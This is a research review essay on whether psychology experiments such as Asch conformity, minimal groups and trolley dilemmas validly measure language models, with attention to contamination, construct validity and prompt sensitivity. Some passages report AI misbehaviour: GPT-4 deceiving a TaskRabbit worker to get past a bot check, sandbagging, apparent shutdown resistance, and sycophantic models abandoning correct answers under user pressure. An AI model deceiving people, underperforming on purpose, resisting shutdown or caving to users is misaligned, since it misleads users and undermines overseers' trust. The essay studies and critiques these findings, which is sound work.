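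Bose's example of a wrong label is "anchoring" for a conformity task, but all the peers give the same wrong answer, so a model that anchored on the first peer's answer would look the same as one that conformed. A framing label avoids this problem. The prompt could also mention "Asch's 1955 line study", which identifies the experiment without naming the behaviour. High conformity would then point to knowledge of the experiment, because the prompt would no longer hint at the expected answer.

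*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) gives a different reason why a model may behave more like people when it knows the design of an experiment. Human subjects bring their own circumstances to a study, while a model has to infer whatever the prompt leaves out. Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini whether a shopper would buy each of 40 grocery products at 11 prices, from zero to twice the normal price. When they asked it in separate prompts to fill in missing details, raising the current price led it to assume a higher price at the last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date.

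In one study, researchers meant to change only the price of a product, but doing so also changed the shopping trip the model simulated. The model's demand curve first rose and then fell as the price increased, while the curve from about 1,000 human respondents sloped downwards. Explaining the experimental design improved the predictions of every model they tested. A prompt that leaves out the design can therefore hide a human-like response, and an effect that appears only after the design is explained isn't necessarily the model acting out an experiment.

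This is a good reason not to treat every gap between named and blind prompts as contamination. This explanation fits Bose's conformity result less well. His blind prompt gives the line lengths, so the model has little to imagine about the task, although it still has to guess why five peers are wrong. Also, Gui and Toubia were using the model to predict shoppers' behavior, and explaining how prices vary gives it no famous result to copy.

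### Other checks for contamination

Testing on new scenarios is the most obvious safeguard, but few researchers do it. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies that compared models with human subjects found only one that compared the model's predictions with human ones on new scenarios. Without such tests, researchers can greatly overestimate how well a model that succeeds on famous studies will do elsewhere. Suppose a model matches people on 90% of the scenarios it has seen in training and 50% of the ones it has not. If 80% of the test scenarios are familiar, it will score 82% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%), and an engineer who relies on that score for new situations will expect the model to match people 82% of the time when it will do so only 50% of the time.

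Hullman and colleagues recommend using models with public training data, or scenarios written after a model's training ended. Researchers can also list every scenario of interest in advance, for example by varying the number of players and the sums of money in an economic game, and test a random sample. The estimate is then valid for the full list even if the model has memorised some of it, but it doesn't cover situations outside the list.

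Researchers can also test a model on studies published after its training data ends. *Simulating Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2024) tested a version of GPT-4 Turbo, whose training data ended in December 2023, on five field experiments published in 2024 and reported that its simulation method still worked. That is a small sample, and research often circulates as drafts or talks long before a journal publishes it, so a publication date alone is weak evidence that a model has never seen the results.

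Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, addressed that problem by checking whether studies had been posted publicly. Their archive contains 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4's predictions still correlated strongly with the results of studies that nobody had published or posted before its training data ended. This is the best evidence that models can predict human effects without recalling the results. However, the predicted effects were about twice the real size. The economist Steve Bickley also cautions that a good forecast doesn't show that a model understands what causes the behaviour. A good forecast also doesn't show that the model would respond that way itself.

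A more direct check is to ask the model what the original study found. Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, which tested whether models could reanalyse the data from 180 published studies. They gave the model each study's reference and main claim, but no data, and asked for the effect size. If the answer came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published figure, they flagged the study as possibly contaminated. Their conclusions largely held after this check, but they warn that a model may have learned something useful from a study even if it can't state the effect size.

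The memory test has the opposite weakness for famous experiments. Almost any capable model can report that about a third of the answers in Asch's study followed the majority, so the test would flag every adaptation of his study for language models. But a model that can report a result doesn't necessarily use it. All three of Bose's models gave the right answers in blind prompts, regardless of what their training data contained about Asch. The test is most useful for obscure studies, where a correct answer would be surprising.

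Models' failures to match people can also be evidence against simple recall. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) used public comments that its models might have seen in training, possibly along with readers' reactions. That exposure should have made the models' simulated changes of opinion more human-like, so contamination can't easily explain why they differed from people's. The 12 studies in Liu and colleagues' benchmark are well known, yet where the human study had found an effect, half of the simulated results showed no effect or one in the opposite direction. Among the results that did run in the human direction, 54% were less than half or more than twice the published size. Simple recall of published results would have produced far better agreement.

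Liu and colleagues also tested a weak form of the acting explanation by telling models to answer as human participants in a psychological study. Agreement with people improved on 15 of the 45 hypotheses, worsened on another 15 and barely changed on the rest. A general instruction to act as a participant evidently doesn't reliably produce human effects. The prompts did not name the experiments, so the result is compatible with Bose's finding that a specific label can have a large influence.

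### Findings that later failed in people

Published findings that later failed to replicate allow a sharper test, because the famous result differs from how people actually behave. A model should reproduce the failed finding if it is recalling the original paper, but not if it has learned how people respond.

An early study, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), ran a GPT-3.5 model through studies from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated 28 published experiments with large human samples. Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, extended this to four models: GPT-4o and small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They used 14 text-only studies, nine of which had replicated in people and five of which had not, and collected 1,000 responses for each set-up, at three or four temperatures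 per model. They counted a replication as successful if the effect was significant and in the original direction.

The models mostly failed to reproduce the discredited findings. In nine of the 15 combinations of model and temperature, the models reproduced only findings that had also held up in people. GPT-4o was the main exception. Its scores at a temperature of 1.0 imply that it reproduced three discredited findings and only two that had held up.

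This counts against simple recall of the original papers, but less strongly than it first appears, because the models also missed many of the sound findings, and a model that rarely shows any effect will rarely show a false one. At its lowest temperature, Llama reproduced one of the eight sound findings it could be scored on. At low temperatures, some models gave nearly identical answers every time, which made an effect impossible to calculate, and Saynova and colleagues counted those cases as failed replications. The models' training data may also have included reports that the findings had failed, since Many Labs 2 published its results in 2018, well before these models existed. A cleaner test would use findings that failed to replicate only after a model's training data ended.

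Experiments that originally found no effect provide a similar test, and Cui and colleagues' models mostly produced significant effects anyway. The models can't have been recalling the published results, which were null. But they may have learned from the research literature that whatever an experimenter varies usually makes a difference, and answered accordingly. New scenarios and unpublished studies wouldn't rule this out, because a model can often guess from the materials what the researchers hope to find. Researchers would need new experiments in which the obvious guess about how people will respond is wrong.

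## The view that human concepts must be validated afresh for models

If a model followed a wrong majority even in a blind prompt with invented content, neither recall of Asch's results nor acting would easily explain its answers. Some researchers would still hesitate to call this conformity, because the evidence that Asch's task measures conformity comes from people. The model might just be repeating the most common answer in its prompt.

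This view concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, argues that validity is a property of a particular interpretation of scores, not of the test itself, so a test needs new evidence when the subject changes. This position is compatible with the parahuman account. New evidence could show that models conform much as people do, but researchers would have to collect it before applying the word "conform" to models.

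### What a conforming model should and should not do

A test has *content validity* if its tasks cover all the important parts of a concept. Asch's line-judging task covers only a small part of conformity, because the question is easy, the majority is unanimous and one answer is clearly right. A fuller test would add hard questions, matters of opinion and groups whose members disagree.

The choice of tasks can greatly affect a test's results. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. After a model answered a question, a user pushed a different answer or an opinion for three more turns. By the end, models endorsed the user's claim in 1.3% of conversations about established facts, 29.7% about logic puzzles where refuting the claim took many clues, and 77.0% about personal choices.

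Yang and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to the results, with a fit of 0.523 (McFadden's R², which is 0 for a model that explains nothing). The fit fell by 0.485 when they left out the type of task, by 0.139 when they left out which language model was answering, and by only 0.009 when they left out the user's tactics. A score based on one type of task may therefore reflect the task more than the language model. Researchers also have to decide what belongs in the concept. Endorsing someone's personal choice contradicts no fact, so a test that averages it with giving way on a fact mixes two different behaviours.

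*Convergent validity* means that tests of closely related properties give similar results. For example, a model that gives in to a unanimous group should also tend to give in to a confident user. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, tested 15 models with one authoritative user and with a unanimous group of three agents. The rates of giving in were correlated (R² = 0.31, p = 0.03), so differences between models on one test accounted for 31% of the differences on the other. Zhang and Chen see this as a sign of a shared mechanism. But some models may be less sure of their answers and give way to anyone, which would produce the same correlation.

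*Discriminant validity* is the opposite requirement. The score should not track properties that the test isn't meant to measure, such as ignorance. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models each question 50 or 100 times and calculated the entropy of the answers:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of runs that give a particular answer. H is 0 if every run gives the same answer and 1 if the runs split evenly between two answers. Guo and colleagues then let the model answer once more, suggested a wrong option and recorded whether it switched.

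On economics questions, models switched 10.1% of the time on average when H was 0, meaning the model gave the same answer every time, and 37.6% when it was higher. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rates were 7.0% and 77.2%. The gap was smaller on medical diagnosis, at 29.0% and 39.6%. Uncertainty therefore explains some of the switching, but much of it remains when H is 0. A conformity test that ignores uncertainty will tend to rank a poorly informed model as more conformist than a well-informed one, even if both treat their peers' answers the same way. A general tendency to say yes could also inflate the score. Lin cites models that agreed with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

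For an engineer, the most useful property is *predictive validity*, which means that test scores predict behaviour outside the test. If a conformity test has this property, a model that scores high on it should be more likely than others to adopt a teammate's mistake during real work. Bose tested single models with scripted peers and limits his claims to that setting, so his results can't show whether conformity scores predict behaviour in real work.

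Research on model personality suggests that such forecasts can fail. Lin describes a model that scored low on extraversion on a questionnaire but wrote highly extraverted replies to open-ended scenarios. In simulated Milgram experiments, models told to be highly agreeable stopped giving shocks much earlier than models with no personality prompt, which Lin counts as a reversal of the expected relationship. Adapting a test to models can help. Scores on one inventory, based on a word-association test, correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of the models' writing.

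### From a reliable score to a psychological claim

Lin's framework combines psychometrics, the study of what scores mean, with causal inference, the study of what researchers can conclude about cause and effect from an experiment. Psychologists have mostly kept the two apart. Researchers who study models need both, because the same output often serves as a measurement of a trait and as the result of an experiment.

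A conformity test must first be reliable, because if two equivalent versions give very different scores, neither can measure anything well. The correlation between a test and a perfectly measured outcome can't exceed the square root of the test's reliability. A test with a reliability of 0.40 could therefore correlate at most about 0.63 (√0.40) with the mistakes that agents copy from one another, even if conformity were the only cause of those mistakes.

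A reliable test isn't necessarily valid. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answers every time, even if some of them only reflect a bias in its training text. Lin asks for evidence about the content of the test, the process that produces the answers, how answers to different items relate to each other, how they relate to other measures, and the consequences of using the scores.

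In an experiment, the manipulation must also have caused the change, the result must hold beyond one model and prompt, and the statistics must suit answers that all come from the same weights. The manipulation and the outcome must also be what the researcher says they are. For example, in Bose's main design, naming Asch's experiment raised one model's conformity from 0% to 83.3%. The rest of the task stayed the same, so the label clearly caused the rise. But it would be wrong to attribute the 83.3% to peer pressure, because the same five peers produced no conformity without the label.

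Lin similarly argues that the prompt "Everyone agrees with X. What do you think?" may change a model's answer because similar sentences precede agreement in the training text. Human conformity, in Lin's account, involves protecting one's status, wanting to belong and avoiding rejection. This is a good argument against attributing normative influence to models. It is a weaker argument against attributing informational influence to them, because a person who knows nothing about X could also treat general agreement as evidence, without caring about status.

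In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) says that the amount of evidence required depends on the claim. A researcher who uses a model to sort text mainly needs accurate and consistent labels, while one who says that a model has a trait needs evidence that the score reflects that trait. A researcher who compares models with people must also first establish measurement invariance, meaning that the same score stands for the same level of the trait in both groups. Without it, a conformity rate of 37% in both people and a model may not reflect the same level of conformity.

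Passing the usual statistical tests may not be enough either. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four older models a questionnaire about Amazon's product recommendations, with items such as "It is easy to understand product recommendations." The answers generally met the criteria for convergent, discriminant and predictive validity, although LLaMA-2's fell short on convergent validity. Li and colleagues regard this as support for using psychological tests on models.

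Their method suggests a more modest interpretation. They started each run with a random answer to a random question, then had the model predict every further answer from the ones already in the prompt. A model that had learned how people's answers go together would produce the right correlations without having any intention to shop at Amazon, which some of the items were supposed to measure.

### How often researchers check

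In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. Of the articles presenting these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted fairly weak evidence, such as authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users want. About a third (35.2%) compared the benchmark with others that measure similar properties, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

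These figures depend partly on judgement, and two reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately (0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Still, many of these benchmarks test skills such as mathematics or coding, which usually have right answers. A right answer is harder to define in a test of conformity, so researchers who adapt social psychology need to do more to show that their tests are valid.

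Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied factor analysis to models' scores on 19 tasks from a public leaderboard. Factor analysis is a method for finding a few underlying abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. A standard analysis found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor (R² = 0.474), so it may partly reflect model size rather than general ability.

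Kearns's alternative treats size as a cause of abilities and allows for measurement error. Using it, Kearns found two large factors, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with a smaller average error than an existing method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637). The dominant factor may not have split because size was included, since the largest factors explained almost the same shares (41% and 37%) when Kearns applied the same transformation to the scores but left size out.

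The attempt is still a useful warning about social traits. If conformity, obedience and anchoring scores rose and fell together across models, the cause might be a general susceptibility to influence, or it might just be that smaller models know less.

### The comparison with ape language

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make similar criticisms of research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers don't want. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

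The best-known of these apes, a chimpanzee called Washoe, learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such examples without working out how often they would occur by chance. Herbert Terrace, a former enthusiast, then recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim. One of Nim's longest "sentences", at 16 signs, was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Terrace found that trainers were unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. People had made the same mistake decades earlier with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his trainer's cues.

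Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdotes. In a famous example, GPT-4 deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Control conditions are also often too weak. In a study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer some questions wrongly and found that they did, as one would also expect from a model that follows instructions.

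The scenario used in an experiment can make an ordinary result look sinister. Researchers have told models both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, then described the mixed results as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing a similar conflict about desserts, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If the results are mixed in the same way, they show how the model handles conflicting instructions.

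Summerfield and colleagues also object to some uses of the term "evaluation awareness". In one study, models identified which transcripts came from tests at a rate better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues reply that a program can distinguish indoor photographs from outdoor ones without being able to detect whether its own computer is indoors. To show that awareness affects a model's behaviour, researchers would have to vary the signs that the model itself is being tested and see whether its answers change. For conformity, Bose's comparison of named and blind prompts comes closer to doing this, and his named prompt may work much like the cues from Nim's trainers.

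Summerfield and colleagues grant that the analogy fails in one respect, because models are improving fast. Their paper dates from July 2025 and criticises the studies available then, so it can't show that later models don't scheme. They also consider the objection that researchers should accept weaker evidence because scheming could be catastrophic. They answer that the stakes shouldn't affect how researchers judge the evidence. They are right about what to believe, but a developer can still take precautions against a danger that nobody has firmly established.

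### Three ports that failed

Bose's adapted experiments show that a test can follow the original human procedure and still fail to measure the intended effect. People are more likely to agree to a request after an unexpected favour. In Bose's version, a scripted peer either did the model a favour or did not, then asked for something costly. With or without the favour, the model complied 100% of the time when given an agreeable persona and about 0% of the time when given a disagreeable one. The favour could not have raised a rate of 100%, and the single sentence describing the model's character had evidently determined its answer in both cases.

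Without a persona, the favour had some scope to change compliance, but its effect was inconsistent. Compliance was 1.23 times as high with the favour as without it in the named prompt with textbook content, and 0.77 times as high in the blind prompt with invented content. Since the prompts differ in both naming and content, we can't tell from these figures which difference reversed the effect. The experiment ended up measuring the persona, a kind of problem Bose calls a failure of intervention validity.

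The false consensus task failed because Bose scored the model's estimates of how many others agreed with it against further runs of the same model. If 95% of runs prefer the same option and each run estimates that 80% of respondents will agree, the error is −15 points, the reverse of the human bias, even though 80% might be a good estimate for a human crowd. Any task adapted from human studies that compares an answer with the distribution of other subjects' answers will have the same problem unless it uses an outside population.

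The minimal-group experiment tests whether people favour their own group even when the groups are almost meaningless, such as people who prefer Klee's paintings and people who prefer Kandinsky's. In Bose's port, gpt-oss-120B divided points between two such groups, or between invented groups assigned by a coin flip. The model often declined, and the refusal rate depended heavily on the prompt:

| Prompt | Agreeable persona | No persona | Disagreeable persona |
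|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, textbook groups | 0.0% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| Named, textbook groups | 2.5% | 23.8% | 1.9% |
| Blind, invented groups | 1.9% | 19.4% | 4.4% |
| Named, invented groups | 3.8% | 10.0% | 3.8% |

When the model had no persona, naming the study made it refuse more often for the textbook groups and less often for the invented ones. Bose suggests the label made it clearer that the coin-flip groups were part of a harmless exercise. Either persona made the model much more willing to take part, although he can't say whether any assigned identity would do the same.

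The refusals make the remaining answers hard to interpret. Bose measured favouritism as the points given to one's own group minus those given to the other group, divided by the total. In named prompts with textbook groups, the index was between 0.215 and 0.248 without a persona or with the agreeable one, compared with about 0.35 in people. If the index among the usable answers was 0.22 in both cases, then with 23.8% of runs missing, the index for all runs could be as low as −0.07, if every refusing run would have given all its points to the other group, or as high as 0.41, if every one would have given them all to its own. That range includes both no favouritism and more than people show. With 2.5% missing, the index could only be between 0.19 and 0.24.

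Missing answers matter in human research too, but in Bose's experiment, the safety training that may affect favouritism may also determine which answers researchers see. Bose had planned to combine each effect's direction and size into a single replication score, but he dropped it because it hid the differences between effects, and reported a separate profile for each one.

### Is behaviour enough?

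Psychologists can't observe conformity directly in people either. They infer it from answers, and Asch could publish his findings without identifying the mechanism in his students' brains. Critics who reject the same answers as evidence when they come from a model may be applying a standard that human psychology could not meet. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro calls one version of this the "mimicry trap", in which people accept that an entity performed well but dismiss the performance as imitation. He sees the pattern in debates about animals and language models, and in the eighteenth-century reception of the enslaved poet Phillis Wheatley.

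This reply succeeds against anyone who would call a model's behaviour mere imitation no matter what the model did. It also weakens the demand for human-like drives, since researchers often disagree about which drives are at work in people. But it doesn't remove the need for validation, because psychologists infer a trait from many tests and a long record of how people's behaviour in one situation relates to their behaviour in others, not from one behaviour in one setting. Terrace concluded that Nim's signs weren't good evidence of language because he had examined more of Nim's behaviour, not because Nim was a chimpanzee.

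Others would drop the question of inner states and define conformity as changing an answer towards that of a majority. *Dispositionalist* theories in philosophy, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses, offer some support for definitions like this. They define mental states such as beliefs by a system's tendencies to behave and reason in certain ways. On some of these theories, language agents can have beliefs and desires even though they are built very differently from people.

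A behavioural definition is enough for an engineer who wants to know how often a particular agent will copy a wrong answer from five others. The engineer can count the copied answers under realistic conditions without knowing whether the agent wants to belong. Researchers can also build behavioural measures specifically for models. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a measure of how sycophantic a chatbot is in conversation, which clearly separated chatbots that researchers had set to be more or less sycophantic. This was a fairly easy test because the differences were deliberate, but the result is better evidence about chatbots than a scale validated only on people would provide.

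Content and predictive validity matter just as much when conformity is defined by behaviour, because a tendency covers many situations and 120 answers about lines sample very few of them. A behavioural definition also can't justify borrowing a remedy from human research. If a model follows the majority because the prompt hints that it should, rewording the prompt may solve the problem and adding a dissenting agent may do nothing. Summerfield and colleagues draw a similar distinction for scheming. A model that causes harm only when told to is dangerous, but people can give it different instructions. That may not help with a model that pursues harmful goals of its own.

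## How much the results depend on the wording of the prompt

Even a purely behavioural definition of conformity assumes that a model would behave much the same if the prompt were worded slightly differently, but models often don't. Lin describes GPT models that seemed to have human-like moral preferences, but many of those preferences reversed when other researchers changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This is *prompt sensitivity*, a change in a result caused by wording or format that should make no difference.

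A model can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer when the new wording changes the meaning. A model that always said "yes" would show no prompt sensitivity, so it would get a perfect score on a test that measured only the stability of answers. An effect found in a prompt-sensitive model may disappear with the next prompt, whereas a model that ignores changes in meaning may match people on the original version of an experiment but not when the situation changes.

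### Same answer, different meaning

In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested whether language models fail to follow a change of meaning. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder and colleagues changed a few words, or sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 of these scenarios. In one, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" became cutting it off "to shave him".

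A group of 374 Americans rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions. One of the models, Centaur, is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that researchers outside the study had trained further on about 10 million human answers from 160 experiments.

| Rater | Correlation between original and reworded ratings | Mean shift in rating, in points | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items |
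|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

People gave a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners an average rating of 2.60, which fell to −1.35 when "wrongfully" was changed to "rightfully". GPT-4o-mini's rating barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81.

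Some of the reworded scenarios are odd, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People disagreed more about them than about the originals, so the human average is not always clearly the right answer. But GPT-4o-mini gave −3.90, almost the worst possible rating, to a marathon runner who stayed on the course in order to win, when the runner in the original scenario had taken a shortcut. It looks much more like the model missed the change than like an unusual moral opinion.

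The evidence that rewording affects models differently from people is weaker for Llama and Centaur. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither model's correlation between original and reworded ratings differed significantly from the human correlation. But separate regression lines for people and each model fitted the data significantly better than a shared line (p = 0.007 for Llama and 0.003 for Centaur), so the rewording did affect both models differently from people.

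Schröder and colleagues attribute these results to how well models generalize, meaning how well they handle input they have not seen. A model learns from sequences of tokens, so it should do well on new sequences that resemble those in its training text. But two sentences can be almost identical as sequences and opposite in meaning, and nothing in training guarantees that the model will treat them differently. Psychologists need a model to generalize by meaning, because a new experiment puts people in a situation that earlier experiments did not cover.

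The argument gives a good reason to expect some failures, but how often a given model misses a change of meaning has to be measured. All four models learned from token sequences, yet Llama's ratings moved nearly three times as far as GPT-4o-mini's. Schröder and colleagues themselves note that one classic failure, treating "good" and "bad" as near equivalents, has become less common as models have grown. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites their result alongside a more optimistic one by Lutz and colleagues, in which careful prompt design helped some models approximate the distribution of human answers.

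### Do newer models still miss changes of meaning?

These results may not hold for newer models, because the four tested were old or small. None is a reasoning model, and all are far behind the best models of late 2026. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) comes closest to repeating the test on newer models. It tested nine, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but had no human comparison group, so its results are evidence about whether models respond to a change of meaning, but not about whether they respond as people do.

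Each model acted as an agent in three dilemmas. In one, it was a support agent deciding whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. Libert and colleagues raised the price in five steps, from an insignificant fee to half the customer's monthly pension. Claude recommended the upgrade in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. Most of the other models also recommended it less often as the price rose, but the rates for Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large hardly changed.

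Claude was less responsive in a dilemma about a financial company's data policy. It nearly always told the customer the details, even though the company preferred that it link to the policy online. In one altered version, the company's legal team warned that its internal documents contained errors, and the customer said they would rather read the policy online. Claude still gave the details in some runs. In all the altered versions of this dilemma, everyone involved agreed on one option. Claude chose that option about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

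Newer models can respond to meaning, but not reliably. The changes in this study were easier to notice than a one-letter change, so the results don't show whether a current model would miss the difference between "shaming" and "shaving."

Earlier comparisons gave conflicting results on whether larger models are more human-like than smaller ones, and the answer may depend on the task. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran economic and psychological experiments on several families of models. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, but in tasks about beliefs they often gave rational answers where people show biases. Schröder and colleagues tested older models, so their figures may not hold for current ones, but current models may still differ from people.

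### Same meaning, different answer

Libert and colleagues also used these dilemmas to test prompt sensitivity. They wrote five paraphrases of each dilemma and ran every combination of paraphrase and level 100 times. At one level of one dilemma, the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the action differed by 99 percentage points between two paraphrases. Eight of the nine models had a spread of more than 50 points in at least one case. These figures are each model's largest spread out of 15, so a typical spread is smaller. A model's stability in one dilemma did not reliably predict its stability in another. Llama 3.3 was almost perfectly stable in a dilemma about a chemical spill but had a spread of 73 points in a different dilemma.

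Some difference between paraphrases would appear by chance even if the wording had no effect. To remove it, Libert and colleagues subtract the variance that random sampling alone would produce:

variance due to wording = variance between the observed rates − p(1 − p) ÷ n

Here p is the average rate over the paraphrases and n is the number of runs of each. If the average is 50% and each paraphrase has 100 runs, sampling contributes a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 = 0.0025, or a standard deviation of 5 points. If the observed rates have a standard deviation of 20 points (a variance of 0.04), subtracting the sampling variance leaves 0.0375, or a standard deviation of about 19 points, so sampling explains very little of the spread. Pagliaro, whose sunk cost results Bose cites, also separated sampling error from variation between prompts when testing eleven biases in eight models.

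Prompt sensitivity can also overturn a comparison between models. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini was more utilitarian than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, based on their answers to two standard dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge problem, saving the five requires pushing someone off a bridge. The utilitarian answer in both is to sacrifice one person.

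*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test on four OpenAI models with four versions of each prompt. The original trolley prompt named the problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o said yes 14% of the time. It said yes 100% of the time when the prompt described the situation instead of naming the problem, and 99% of the time when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. With either change, all four models gave the utilitarian answer at least 94% of the time, so the apparent difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models disappeared.

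On the footbridge problem, some of the difference remained. GPT-4o never gave the utilitarian answer to any version. With the original prompt, o3-mini, a reasoning model, refused 86% of the time and gave the utilitarian answer 2% of the time. It gave that answer 71% of the time with the full description.

Refusals and evasive answers also explain most of GPT-4o's low score on the trolley problem. It gave no clear answer in 69% of runs, answered yes in 14% and answered no in 17%. GPT-4o would score as 14% utilitarian if every run were counted, but 45% (14 ÷ 31) if the unclear answers were dropped. Neither number is good evidence of the model's moral views, because it avoided giving advice in most runs.

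Some of these changes alter the meaning of the question as well as its wording. An action can be permissible without being what someone ought to do, so "Should I?" and "Is it morally permissible?" are different questions. This may be why GPT-4o-mini approved of pushing the person in 92% of runs when asked about permissibility and in no more than 7% otherwise. Switching from naming the trolley problem to describing it is better evidence of prompt sensitivity, because the question stays the same.

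Researchers need to check that their paraphrases are equivalent. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two reviewers read 100 altered dilemmas. Both judged that every one preserved the central conflict, but 94% passed all five checks, including one for accidental changes. In studies that skip this step, a model may look unstable when it has responded correctly to a difference between the prompts.

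Researchers should test whether a model's answer stays the same when only the wording of the prompt changes, and whether it changes when the meanings of the answer options change. GPT-4o-mini gave the utilitarian answer to the trolley problem in at least 88% of runs with every version of the prompt that kept the usual meanings of "yes" and "no". When Himmelreich reversed those meanings, it still answered "yes", so its consistency may reflect a bias toward that word rather than a firm moral position.

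### Counting runs or counting wordings

Prompt sensitivity also affects how precise a result is. Suppose a researcher tests whether a wrong majority changes a model's answers. She writes five versions of the prompt and runs each one 1,000 times with the majority and 1,000 times without it. The majority raises the error rate by 25, 15, 5, 0 and 5 percentage points for the five versions, an average of 10.

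If she treats the runs as her sample, she has 5,000 in each arm. With error rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √(0.25 ÷ 5,000 + 0.25 ÷ 5,000) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 12 points, and the effect is highly statistically significant.

If she treats the wordings as her sample, she has only five observations. Their standard deviation is 10 points, so the standard error is 10 ÷ √5, or about 4.5. The average is still 10 points, but with so few observations the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 22, so the average is no longer significantly different from zero.

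Both calculations are correct, but they support different claims. Runs are the right unit for a claim about these five prompts. An engineer whose product uses exactly these five, equally often, can be confident that the majority raises the error rate by about 10 points overall. Lin says that causal claims about models often have to be limited to what happens "under this exact wording".

Wordings are the right unit of analysis for a claim that the model gives way to majorities however the task is phrased. The engineer needs this claim if other agents or users will write the messages, because the model will receive wordings that nobody tested. Ten times as many runs would cut the first standard error to about 0.3 points but leave the second almost unchanged. With 20 wordings that varied as much as these five, the second would fall to about 2.2 points. The added wordings should differ substantially,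 because 20 light edits of one sentence would make the result look more general than it is.

Someone who tests only one wording can't calculate the second standard error. Bose's framing comparison has this limitation, as do human experiments that give many people the same story.

Researchers commit what psychologists call the fixed-effect fallacy when they treat something that varies at random, such as the choice of test items, as if it were fixed. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, warn of a related error, which is to run each prompt once and credit the prompt with differences that came from random sampling. Wadi and Fredette, in *A Monte-Carlo Sampling Framework For Reliable Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also argue that one answer per prompt is too few, and apply repeated sampling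 to tests of cognitive bias.

Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variation in how many ideas the models gave. Differences between repeated runs of the same prompt accounted for 11% of the variation in originality and 34% of the variation in the number of ideas. Five of the ten prompts used different strategies, such as describing the model as highly creative, so the 36% doesn't reflect wording alone. Still, researchers can't assume that a prompt affects every outcome equally, even within one experiment.

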